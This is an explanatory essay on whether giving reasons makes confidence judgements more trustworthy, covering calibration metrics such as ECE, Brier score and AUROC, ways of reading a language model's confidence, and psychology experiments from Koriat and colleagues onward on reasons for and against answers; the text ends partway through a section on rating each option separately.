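# Does giving reasons make confidence more or less trustworthy? Evidence from people and language models

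## What makes confidence trustworthy, and how is it measured?

A confidence judgement is an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. People make such judgements when they take a quiz, forecast the weather or diagnose a patient, and psychologists have compared them with the actual results for decades. Language models, which generate the text of chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also attach a probability to an answer. In experiments, writing out the reasons for an answer does not always improve these estimates, for people or models, though it seems natural that it should.

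In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked paid volunteers in Oregon whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Suppose a woman picks Rome, writes that she remembers a painting of Roman soldiers carrying off Sabine women, and says she is 90% sure. Should this reason make us trust the 90% more? Perhaps the memory is good evidence and 90% is about right. Or perhaps she would have said 70% if she hadn't written a reason, and looking for one made her more confident without changing her answer. We can't tell which from this one correct answer, because someone who said 60% would have been right too, so we need a record of many answers to judge a confidence level.

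### Scoring a record of answers

Suppose she goes on to answer 100 such questions. She gives 60 of her answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 45 of them (75%) right. She gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 (60%) right. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, so a well-calibrated judge is right on 80% of the answers given 80% confidence. Her 0.6 matches her accuracy, but her 0.9 is too high. That overconfidence is realistic, since Koriat and colleagues gave about 75% as the typical accuracy of answers that people hold with 90% confidence.

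Write $p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$ and $y_i$ for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of right answers, when the difference is positive:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i = 0.78-0.69 = 0.09$$

This summary is useful, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in it. If she had got 30 of her 40 doubtful answers right instead of 24, the figure would have dropped to 0.03, even though neither of her two confidence levels would have matched her accuracy.

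Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancelling. To compute it, one sorts the answers into $M$ groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group $B_m$, ignores its sign, and weights it by the size of the group:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| = 0.6\times|0.75-0.90|+0.4\times|0.60-0.60| = 0.09$$

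In the altered case, with 30 doubtful answers right, ECE would be 0.15. Her two confidence levels make the grouping obvious, but real data spread over the whole scale, so the researcher has to choose the groups. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn that the result depends on this choice and that researchers rarely justify it.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

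$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2=\frac{45(0.1)^2+15(0.9)^2+24(0.4)^2+16(0.6)^2}{100}=0.222$$

Lower is better. A perfect record scores 0, and a judge who says 0.5 every time scores 0.25. More than half of her total comes from just 15 answers, the ones she got wrong at 0.9. The meteorologist Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score for rain forecasts (on a scale running to 2, so his figures are double today's). He wanted a rule under which a forecaster could gain nothing by reporting something other than an honest opinion. A line of algebra shows why it works. If the true chance of being right is $q$ and the judge states $p$, the expected score is

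$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The judge cannot change the last term once the answer is fixed, and the term before it is zero only when $p=q$. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

Discrimination is a separate matter: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting half:

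$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(p_{\text{right}}>p_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{right}}=p_{\text{wrong}})$$

Pairing each of the quiz-taker's 69 right answers with each of the 31 wrong ones makes 2,139 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 16 = 720 pairs, and the two tie in 45 × 15 + 24 × 16 = 1,059. With each tie counted as half, AUROC is (720 + 529.5) / 2,139, or about 0.58, which is not much better than the 0.5 expected by chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would not change it.

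These measures can disagree sharply. The table sets her record beside three other imaginary judges of the same 100 answers.

| Confidence given | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 60 answers (45 right), 0.6 to 40 (24 right) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 0.69 to every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 to the same 60 answers, 0.6 to the same 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 |
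| 0.9 to every right answer, 0.8 to every wrong one | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.205 | 1.00 |

The judge who says 0.69 every time is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone decide which answers to double-check. Yet this judge has a better Brier score than the quiz-taker. A standard way of splitting the score, which Koriat and colleagues also used, shows why. Her 0.222 consists of 0.214 from overall accuracy alone, plus 0.0135 for miscalibration, minus 0.0054 for "resolution", a credit for giving different confidence to groups of answers that differ in accuracy. Her confidence does carry some information, but that improves her score by less than her exaggeration worsens it.

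A language model trained to state its confidence can behave much like the constant judge. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) used several methods to train a 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence on mathematics problems. One method produced an ECE of 0.023, which looks excellent, but an AUROC of only 0.508. The model was right 82.8% of the time, and its Brier score of 0.143 is almost exactly what it would have received for stating 82.8% confidence on every problem. Another method produced almost the same ECE, 0.022, but an AUROC of 0.797, a difference that ECE alone would not have revealed.

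Researchers disagree about which property matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it does not test whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, prefer measures of ranking because a system that declines to answer when confidence is low only needs to rank its answers correctly. Each position seems reasonable for its intended use. Someone with the quiz-taker's past record can correct her confidence by reading her future 0.9s as 0.75, which produces the third row of the table, but no such relabelling can extract information from a judge who always says 0.69.

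Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily make confidence more trustworthy. If writing reasons raised her accuracy from 69% to 75% and her average confidence from 0.78 to 0.90, her answers would deserve more trust. But her confidence would deserve less, because it would exceed her accuracy by 15 percentage points instead of 9.

### Reading confidence from a language model

Most experiments treat a person's confidence as whatever the person reports. Several things could count as a language model's confidence, because of how the model produces text. It generates one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. All the earlier text, including the model's own words, therefore influences what comes next.

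A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. At first, people obtained it by adding an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" to the question. Developers have since trained reasoning models to write a long chain of thought without being told to. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such training process. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and writes its reasoning and then its answer between separate markers. It receives one reward for a correct final answer and another for keeping to the format, and training makes the kinds of text that earned rewards more likely. In the first version, R1-Zero, accuracy on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the chains of thought grew much longer. Neither reward depends on how much confidence the text expresses.

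The most direct reading of a model's confidence is the answer-token probability, the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer as it writes them. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens it is a product:

$$p(y\mid x)=p(y_1\mid x)\times p(y_2\mid x,y_1)\times\cdots\times p(y_T\mid x,y_1,\ldots,y_{T-1})$$

A two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.72, their product. Longer answers tend to have lower products, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, here about 0.85. The product is the chance that the model writes those exact words, not the chance that the answer is right. For example, "Rome" and "ancient Rome" split the probability even when both are correct. If a chain of thought $r$ comes before the answer, the probability becomes $p(y\mid x,r)$, which tends to be high whether or not the answer is right, because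 the reasoning has usually already reached its conclusion.

Stated confidence, which papers on language models call "verbalized confidence", is the probability or phrase of certainty that a model gives when asked. A typical prompt asks for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is correct. The model generates its reply token by token, like any other text, so the number may be poor either because the model has no usable internal signal of its errors or because it has one that the number doesn't reflect. Koriat and colleagues made a similar distinction for people, between feeling doubt and translating that feeling into a probability.

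Agreement requires no report. The researcher puts the same question to the model $K$ times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and takes the share of answers $a_k$ that match the most common one, $\hat a$:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_k=\hat a]$$

Researchers use "consistency" to mean the share of a model's sampled answers that match, so seven matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.7. Measuring it takes a lot of compute with reasoning models, because every sample needs a new chain of thought. The measure is also coarse when there are few samples. With two, the only possible values are 0.5 and 1.

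Reasoning can make answer-token probability a worse measure of confidence while making agreement a better one. Welch and colleagues tested models that answer questions about images, with and without a chain of thought. They scored each measure on how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is no better than random order and 1 is perfect. In one model tested on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, reasoning lowered the score for answer-token probability from 0.432 to 0.219 but raised the score for agreement from 0.345 to 0.684. Accuracy also rose. Whether reasoning appears to damage or improve a model's confidence can therefore depend on which measure a paper reports.

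The ranking of confidence measures also varies. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement did. On science and engineering questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.758 and agreement 0.666 with two samples per question; with eight samples, the figures were 0.783 and 0.755. Welch and colleagues found that agreement did better than the model's own verdict on MathVista after reasoning. The two results need not conflict, because Welch and colleagues used ten samples and different models, and asked the model whether its answer was correct instead of asking for a number. The difference between measures can also depend on language. On a multiple-choice test, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.561 for stated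 confidence and 0.429 for answer-token probability in African languages, but hardly any difference between the two in English.

An answer's token probability also depends on the text that precedes it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the preceding text. The average token probability rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether token probability or stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error (ECE). A claim that reasoning makes a model's confidence better or worse is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how confidence was measured and scored.

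The moment of asking matters as well. Finlay and colleagues point out that confidence before reasoning and confidence after it are estimates of different things:

$$P(\text{right}\mid x)\quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{right}\mid x,r,y)$$

Before a model reasons about question $x$, the best estimate of its confidence is the share of its attempts that would succeed. After reasoning, it has a particular chain of thought $r$ and answer $y$ to judge. If a model solves a problem in half its attempts, its confidence should start at 0.5, then fall after a clumsy attempt or rise after a clean one. A change in confidence is therefore not necessarily a fault.

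### Four meanings of "giving reasons"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows two responses to a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then explained how each line of the riddle fits, adding that a white cube looks dark once it is in coffee. A reasoning system worked through the clues, considered a pencil, a coffee bean and a candle, and chose the coffee bean. Both systems gave reasons, but the first used them to justify an answer it had already given, while the second used them to choose its answer.

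Reasoning before choosing an answer can change both the answer and the confidence in it, so any effect on calibration is the combined result of the two changes. Most chains of thought are of this kind, at least in the sense that they appear before the answer.

The sugar cube is an example of defending a choice already made. The reasons come after the answer and favour it, so they are supporting reasons. In the quiz, the remembered painting would be a supporting reason if the woman thought of it only after picking Rome. As long as the answer stands, accuracy cannot improve, so every point the defence adds to average confidence also adds a point to the difference between confidence and accuracy.

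A person who lists reasons against their choice also keeps their answer unless they change their mind, but they look for contradicting reasons instead of supporting ones. A contradicting reason counts against the chosen answer or for a rival. For example, the quiz-taker might write that she cannot name a single Sabine town in Italy.

Weighing rival answers means considering the case for each one. Koriat and colleagues had volunteers fill in a table with reasons for and against both alternatives before they chose. This overlaps with reasoning before choosing, but such reasoning doesn't always include it. A chain of thought may compare several candidates, as in the riddle, or it may state an answer in the first line and then give only arguments for that answer.

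## Does listing reasons for and against an answer improve people's calibration?

Koriat and colleagues used the table of reasons to test their suspicion that people become overconfident by justifying their choices. Someone who leans towards Rome may search her memory mainly for facts that fit Rome, or she may pick Rome first and then review the evidence with a bias towards it. In both cases she gives too little attention to the facts that point to India. The rival idea was that people sense their doubts accurately but translate them badly into numbers. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had some evidence for this, because people in a training study made nearly all their progress after one round of feedback, as if they had learned to adjust their figures. But the progress did not carry over to questions with different content, so poor translation was unlikely to be the only cause. If neglected evidence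 is the problem, writing the evidence down should improve people's calibration even without feedback.

### Filling in the table before choosing

For their first experiment, the researchers recruited 73 volunteers through the University of Oregon's student newspaper. Each volunteer first answered ten general-knowledge questions, choosing one of two answers and writing a probability from 0.5 (a guess) to 1.0 (certainty) that the choice was right. These answers served as the control. The volunteers then received ten new questions, each on its own page above a two-by-two table. The columns were the two possible answers, and the rows were "reasons for" and "reasons against". Almost anything counted as a reason, including vague memories and gut feelings, and the researchers urged people to put something in all four cells. The volunteers also rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7. After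 that, they chose an answer and stated a probability. Each of these questions took about three minutes.

The researchers excluded five people who skipped probabilities or misused the scale, which left 68. Ten answers are too few to measure one person's calibration, so the researchers pooled everyone's answers.

| Measure | Ordinary questions | With the table of reasons | Significant difference? |
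|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers right | 0.629 | 0.669 | no |
| Average confidence | 0.720 | 0.697 | yes (p < 0.05) |
| Overconfidence | 0.091 | 0.028 | yes (p < 0.05) |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.246 | 0.209 | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Miscalibration (lower is better) | 0.022 | 0.005 | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.009 | 0.018 | no |

The typical gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from about 15 percentage points to about 7, estimated roughly by taking the square root of miscalibration, which is an average of squared gaps. Koriat and colleagues called this calibration "one of the best we have ever observed". They compared it with the training study, in which 12 people answered 11 sessions of 200 questions, with feedback after each session, and cut their overconfidence from 0.063 to 0.020. Filling in the table of reasons achieved about as much without feedback.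 People who filled it in wrote 0.5 more often and 1.0 less often, and their remaining overconfidence was mostly in answers they had marked 0.9 or 1.0.

Overconfidence fell by 6.3 percentage points, but only 2.3 points of that came from lower average confidence. The other 4 came from a higher share of right answers. If accuracy had stayed at 62.9%, overconfidence would still have been 6.8 points. The rise in accuracy was not statistically significant, and luck may explain some of it, because each person answered different questions with and without the table, although the researchers had matched the sets closely for difficulty. The rise may also be real, since people who consider both answers before choosing could well choose better. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

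Another weakness was that everyone answered the ordinary questions first, so people might have improved through practice or because a demanding task made them take the questions more seriously.

### Writing one reason after choosing

The next experiment dealt with both problems. Two hundred new volunteers answered 30 ordinary questions, then 30 more on which they chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then gave a probability. One group of 66 wrote the best reason for their choice, another 66 wrote the best reason against it, and the remaining 68 wrote one of each. If effort improves calibration, a supporting reason should help about as much as a contradicting one, and writing both should help most. If people neglect contrary evidence, asking them for a supporting reason should change nothing, because they already think of supporting reasons.

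In this table the figure before each arrow is for the ordinary questions, and the figure after it is for the questions with reasons.

| Reason written | Share right | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting (66 people) | 0.624 → 0.622 | 0.722 → 0.716 | 0.098 → 0.094 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| Contradicting (55 people) | 0.638 → 0.653 | 0.713 → 0.704 | 0.074 → 0.052 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
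| One of each (68 people) | 0.645 → 0.646 | 0.712 → 0.703 | 0.067 → 0.057 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

The only statistically significant change in the table is the fall in miscalibration among people who wrote a contradicting reason. Writing supporting reasons had practically no effect, which counts against effort as the explanation. It also counts against practice, because the people who wrote supporting reasons had just as much practice as the others. Calibration also showed no steady trend within either half of the session.

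The result for supporting reasons suggests that writing down the painting as a reason after choosing Rome would not have made the quiz-taker more confident. Koriat and colleagues' explanation is that she would have thought of it anyway.

The group that wrote contradicting reasons has 55 people in the table instead of 66 because the researchers excluded 11 from the main analysis for writing only or mostly supporting reasons. This could have distorted the result, since people who can't think of anything against their own answer may also differ from others in how overconfident they are. But the improvement in calibration was still significant when the researchers put the 11 back in. Volunteers seemed to find it harder to produce one contradicting reason than to produce one reason of each kind, and even some of the 55 occasionally wrote a supporting reason by mistake.

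The evidence that contradicting reasons help and supporting reasons don't is weaker than the usual summary suggests. Average confidence fell by 0.9 percentage points among people who wrote a contradicting reason and by 0.6 among people who wrote a supporting one. Overconfidence in the contradicting group fell by 2.2 points, which was not significant, and more than half of that drop came from better accuracy rather than lower confidence. The supporting group and the group that wrote both kinds of reason differed by more than that, 3.1 points, on the ordinary questions, where their instructions were identical.

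The evidence for a difference between giving one contradicting reason and giving a pair of reasons is especially weak. Miscalibration fell by 0.006 in both groups, but the fall was statistically significant in only one. Koriat and colleagues compared each group's calibration with its own calibration on ordinary questions and reported no test of whether one group improved more than another, so their data do not show that a contradicting reason works better alone than alongside a supporting one.

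They did try to explain why the pairs had failed, though, by looking at what people had written. In the pairs, the contradicting reason was seldom independent of the supporting one, and often just qualified it or cast some doubt on it. The quiz-taker might write that she remembers a painting of Roman soldiers with Sabine women, and then, as her reason against, that she isn't certain of the title. That weakens her evidence for Rome but doesn't support India. People who had to write only a contradicting reason could not base it on a supporting one in this way.

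Another possible explanation was that people had filled in the table before choosing an answer but had written their pair of reasons afterwards. To test this, the researchers had another 44 people write one reason for each answer before choosing. Their calibration was no better than on their own ordinary questions. This is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, because the procedure was close to a small version of the table. One reason per answer may be too few, and people may need to look for every objection they can find, as the table required. Or these people may have silently chosen an answer before writing, which the researchers could not prevent.

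### How people used the reasons they wrote

The tables from the first experiment also show which reasons went with high confidence. Koriat and colleagues analysed the reasons of 62 people, after dropping six who had not rated the strength of their reasons properly. Over ten questions, these people wrote an average of 18.3 reasons for an answer and 13.4 against one. They also rated their reasons for an answer as stronger than their reasons against one (3.8 versus 3.5 for the first reason in a cell).

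These counts do not depend on which answer the person chooses, so "The Romans fought the Sabines" is a reason for Rome either way. Once the person has chosen, a reason supports the choice if it is for the chosen answer or against the rejected one, and contradicts the choice if it is against the chosen answer or for the rejected one. The researchers correlated the number of reasons of each of these four types with stated confidence. A correlation of 1 would mean that confidence rose with the number of reasons in a perfect straight line, and 0 that there was no straight-line relationship.

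| Type of reason | Correlation of confidence with number of reasons | With strength of the first reason | With total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the chosen answer | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Against the rejected answer | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| For the rejected answer | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Against the chosen answer | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

The top two rows are supporting reasons and the bottom two are contradicting reasons. Average confidence was under 0.6 when the first reason for the chosen answer had a strength below 3, and 0.9 when it had a strength of 7. But people who had just written a strong argument for the other answer were, on average, no less confident than people who had written a weak one.

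Writing contradicting reasons can improve calibration even if the strength of those reasons makes no difference to confidence. Koriat and colleagues argued that the two findings concern different comparisons. Being asked for contradicting reasons may lower a person's confidence on every question, which appears when comparing questions with and without the request. The correlations compare only questions that came with the request. Suppose the quiz-taker would normally give 0.9 to one answer and 0.7 to another, and that looking for contradicting reasons lowers each number by 0.03, whatever she finds. Her average confidence falls, so she is less overconfident. But the strength of her contradicting reasons has no correlation with her confidence, and her supporting reasons still determine which answer gets the higher number.

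That answer is coherent, but it makes the benefit less impressive. People who used contradicting reasons as evidence would lower their confidence most on the questions where the objections were strongest, and the participants apparently did not. The researchers added that their format might have encouraged people to neglect the objections, since it asked for the right answer and the probability of being right. People asked for the probability that they were wrong might have paid more attention to the objections.

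### Better judgement or a hint to lower the number?

If the content of the objections hardly matters, being asked for them may itself lower people's stated confidence. Someone asked 30 times why she might be wrong could reasonably conclude that she is supposed to sound less sure. Two of the original researchers raised this possibility themselves. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) wrote in *Categorical Confidence* that the few methods that had reduced overconfidence seemed "directive", meaning that they may have suggested to people how to change their numbers without giving them a better feeling for what they knew. The researchers therefore tried a method without such a suggestion. People sorted questions into piles by how sure they were of the answers, then gave one probability for each pile. These participants were about as overconfident as people in earlier studies.

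People can lower their stated confidence without learning to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence* (1983), the final report on a research project by Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, describes a test of eight academics who studied confidence judgements. They knew about overconfidence, and their average confidence across 500 questions was slightly below their accuracy. Fischhoff and Lichtenstein regarded this as a technical correction, and thought that greater sensitivity to one's own knowledge would require a change in how people think, "not just in the kinds of numbers that they produce".

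They nevertheless doubted that a hint explained the effect of contradicting reasons, because people had ignored plainer hints. Telling volunteers that others like them were overconfident had made no difference, and neither had explicitly inviting them to answer 0.5 to everything if they were only guessing. This is a fair point, but a remark at the start of a session is easier to forget than a request that comes with every question.

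Resolution is a better test because merely lowering the confidence ratings cannot improve it. In the experiment with the table, resolution doubled from 0.009 to 0.018, which is consistent with people having learned something about their answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The published results for the experiment with single reasons do not include resolution. The original data therefore slightly favour better judgement as the explanation, but they do not rule out the hint.

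### Attempts to repeat the finding

Perceptronics summarises an early study by Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein, one of the original researchers, in which listing reasons did not improve calibration. Volunteers first answered ten ordinary questions. They then listed reasons for and against an answer to each of ten new questions before answering them. The study kept the original's main idea, that people should consider the evidence on both sides before committing themselves, but volunteers wrote about an answer the researchers had chosen in advance instead of filling in a table for both answers.

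Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, called the original results promising but wrote that researchers had since had difficulty replicating them. They cited Fischhoff and MacGregor (1982) and Yates, Lee and Shinotsuka (1992) without giving figures for either, and it is hard to know how much weight these two studies should carry. Perceptronics' summary of the 1982 study does not mention anyone listing reasons. It describes three experiments on predictions about the following month, such as the results of elections and sports matches, in which people were about as overconfident as they are about general knowledge. Sieck and colleagues suggested that replication was difficult because people do not store what they know as reasons for and against, and because struggling to recall objections to a favoured answer may make it seem safer.

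They had more success when they asked for a full explanation of each answer. In their second experiment, 141 students at Ohio State University answered 30 questions about personal finance. In one, students had to pick the type of car insurance that pays for damage to your own car when you cause an accident, and the options were "collision" (the right answer) and a wrong answer such as "liability". One group chose an answer and gave a single confidence rating from 50% to 100%. A second group chose an answer, then rated each option separately, as if it were the only one on a true-or-false test. A third group did the same, but before rating each option they had to assume it was true and type an explanation of why.

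The separate ratings did not have to add up to 100%, so the researchers converted them into a single confidence:

$$\text{confidence in A}=\frac{C(A)}{C(A)+C(B)}$$

A student who rated "collision" at 80% and "liability" at 40% would have a confidence of 80 / 120, or 67%, in "collision". Students who gave a single figure were the most overconfident. Those who explained both answers were the least overconfident, and on some questions they were underconfident.

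This study doesn't count as a replication because its design doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. No group explained both answers and then gave the usual single confidence rating. In the researchers' first experiment, with 184 students, separate ratings reduced overconfidence without any written explanations, so at least part of the improvement came from the way the students reported their confidence. The study does suggest that an argument for the rival answer may be more useful than a list of objections to one's own, perhaps because it is easier to write.

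*The use of alternative reasons in probabilistic judgment* (Baron and Gürçay-Morris, 2023) provides more recent support. Volunteers assigned probabilities to three possible answers to almanac questions. In one of the three studies, forcing people to think of contradicting reasons, which the researchers call "alternative reasons", reduced overconfidence. Gürçay-Morris's dissertation, *The Use Of Alternative Reasons In Probabilistic Judgment* (2018), describes what appears to be the same experiment and calls the decrease "slight". In a follow-up, people estimated quantities instead of choosing among answers, and the same intervention neither improved accuracy nor reduced overconfidence.

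These results make it likely that contradicting reasons sometimes reduce overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, but only slightly. The best single estimate for a contradicting reason written after the choice is still the 2.2 percentage points from 1980, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The 6.3 points from the full table are the most favourable result, but most of that depends on a gain in accuracy that was not itself significant, so it would be unwise to expect as much from asking someone to list pros and cons. These results don't show that the effect is zero, because a study with ten questions per person could easily miss a true effect of two or three points.

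A related experiment gives some idea of how such an effect might work. *The Use of Alternative Reasons in Probabilistic Judgments* (Gürçay and Baron, 2016) tested whether an hour of online training could teach adults "actively open-minded thinking", the habit of looking for evidence against one's own view. People answered 20 almanac questions twice and wrote down their reasons. Between the two rounds, 51 of them took the training and 60 did not. Those who took it went on to write more alternative reasons, and their overconfidence fell more than the other group's, at least on the simpler of two measures. Average overconfidence across both groups fell from 0.11 in the first round to 0.08 in the second.

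But people who wrote more alternative reasons were only slightly less overconfident than the rest. The correlation was −0.10 in the first round, which was not significant, and −0.18 in the second. Trained people's Brier scores improved more than untrained people's on questions they got wrong, but did slightly, though not significantly, worse by comparison on questions they got right, and the training produced no significant gain overall. Anyone who becomes less confident about everything will score better on wrong answers and worse on right ones, so a general drop in confidence could produce this pattern even if trained people were no better at recognising which of their answers were wrong.

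## Why does explaining an answer make people surer of it?

Writing a supporting reason did not make people more confident in the 1980 experiment. But explanation has a strong effect when the researcher picks a possibility, such as a candidate winning an election, and asks people to explain or imagine it. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed such experiments and found that people then express more confidence that the possibility is true.

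### Treating a possibility as true

*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an early study by Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz (1977). People read case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have done something specific, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, and explaining it gave them no new facts about the patient, but they still came to think the event was more likely.

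Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested how well such a belief survives after the evidence for it is discredited. In their second experiment, 60 Stanford students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, and saw each one's answers to a risk-taking test. For half the students the successful firefighter was the risk-taker, and for the other half he was the cautious one. Twenty students wrote an explanation of the relationship they had found, then learned that the researchers had invented both cases. Another 20 learned this without writing anything. The last 20 wrote nothing and made their estimates before being told that the cases were invented.

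All the students then estimated the percentage of risky choices that successful and unsuccessful firefighters would make on five new questions. The table gives the estimate for successful firefighters minus the estimate for unsuccessful ones, in percentage points, so a negative figure means the students expected successful firefighters to be more cautious.

| Group | Saw a risk-taker succeed | Saw a cautious firefighter succeed | Gap |
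|---|---|---|---|
| Still believed the cases, no explanation | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Knew the cases were invented, no explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |
| Knew the cases were invented, had written an explanation | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |

Students who knew that the cases were fictitious should have returned to their earlier beliefs, which would have closed the gap. Those who had written nothing closed more than half of it, while those who had written an explanation closed only about a sixth. The effect of explaining was statistically significant on this measure and on the three measures combined, but not on the most direct one, an estimate for the original test. The size of the effect is uncertain because each cell had ten students.

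The students explained opposite claims about equally well, and the claims can't both be true. So the extra confidence people get from explaining a claim is poor evidence that the claim is right. But Anderson and colleagues allowed that some lasting change could be reasonable, because a person looking for an explanation may remember real evidence that she had overlooked.

Imagining an outcome may be enough to make people surer of it, even if they don't explain it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Some students also had to explain the result they had imagined, but their predictions were no different from those of students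 who had only imagined it. In a second experiment, with 93 students, imagining a good season for a college football team made students more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but it did not affect their predictions of the team's record.

Carroll attributed the effect to availability, the tendency to judge an event as likely when it comes to mind easily. Koehler argued that people who explain or imagine something temporarily assume it is true, then assess how plausibly it accounts for the evidence. If so, any task that requires this assumption should be enough to raise confidence, which fits the finding that explaining added nothing to the effect of imagining.

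According to Koehler, the assumption can raise confidence by changing how people represent the problem, how they evaluate the evidence and what information they look for. Suppose a researcher asks the quiz-taker to explain why the Sabines belonged to ancient Rome. She stops comparing Rome with India and considers only Rome. She judges her memory of the painting by how well it fits Rome, and a vague memory may start to look like support. She then searches for more facts about Rome rather than India.

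The trouble is that a good fit with one answer doesn't make that answer probable. Say she would have such a memory with probability 0.9 if the Sabines were Roman and 0.6 if they were Indian, since she often muddles paintings. If the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of Rome is now

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.6}=0.6$$

Someone who considers only Rome sees the 0.9 and never works out the 0.6 for India that should temper it.

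### How a familiar answer becomes a confident one

In these experiments, the researcher chooses which possibility people will treat as true. In their Assess-Search-Construct model, Sieck and colleagues proposed that people answering a quiz do much the same unprompted, choosing a possibility themselves and treating it as true.

Their car-insurance question is about cover for damage to your own car. According to the model, one option, say "collision", immediately seems more familiar than the other in the context of the question, before the person has consciously recalled anything about insurance. She tentatively assumes that "collision" is right and searches her memory using that word and the key words of the question as cues, mostly leaving out the other option, "liability". She uses the facts she recalls to build an explanation of why collision insurance would cover the damage. If the explanation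 is at least minimally acceptable, she chooses "collision". Her confidence then depends on how complete and coherent the explanation seems, and on how easily the facts came to mind.

Sieck and colleagues assume that nearly any explanation is good enough for a student taking a quiz, so familiarity determines her answer, while the search and the explanation determine her confidence. Because these sources are only partly correlated, calibration should be poor. Her confidence should also be too high on average, because she never constructs an explanation for "liability". Even a weak one would give her some reason for doubt. They call this neglect of the other answer "option fixation".

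The model depends on people being easily satisfied with their own explanations. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named this tendency the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe their explanations are more detailed and complete than they are. In their experiments, people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, and gave lower ratings after trying to write out how the devices work. The illusion concerns understanding rather than correctness, since someone can know that collision insurance is the correct answer without being able to say much about insurance. But a person who mistakes a thin explanation for a full one will probably put too much trust in the answer it supports. The drop in ratings also suggests that writing an explanation can make people less sure of themselves if it has to be detailed enough to expose gaps in their understanding.

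### Rating each option as if it stood alone

If people are overconfident because they neglect one option, making them evaluate it should reduce their overconfidence. Koriat's group proposed in 1980 that people collect reasons in a biased way. That explanation does not lead to the same prediction, because someone who considers both options but favours arguments for her preferred one could still do so when rating each option separately.

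In the first experiment by Sieck and colleagues, students took the finance quiz without writing explanations. Some gave the two options ratings that added up to 100%, while others rated each option separately. Half of each group chose an answer before rating anything, and half did not.

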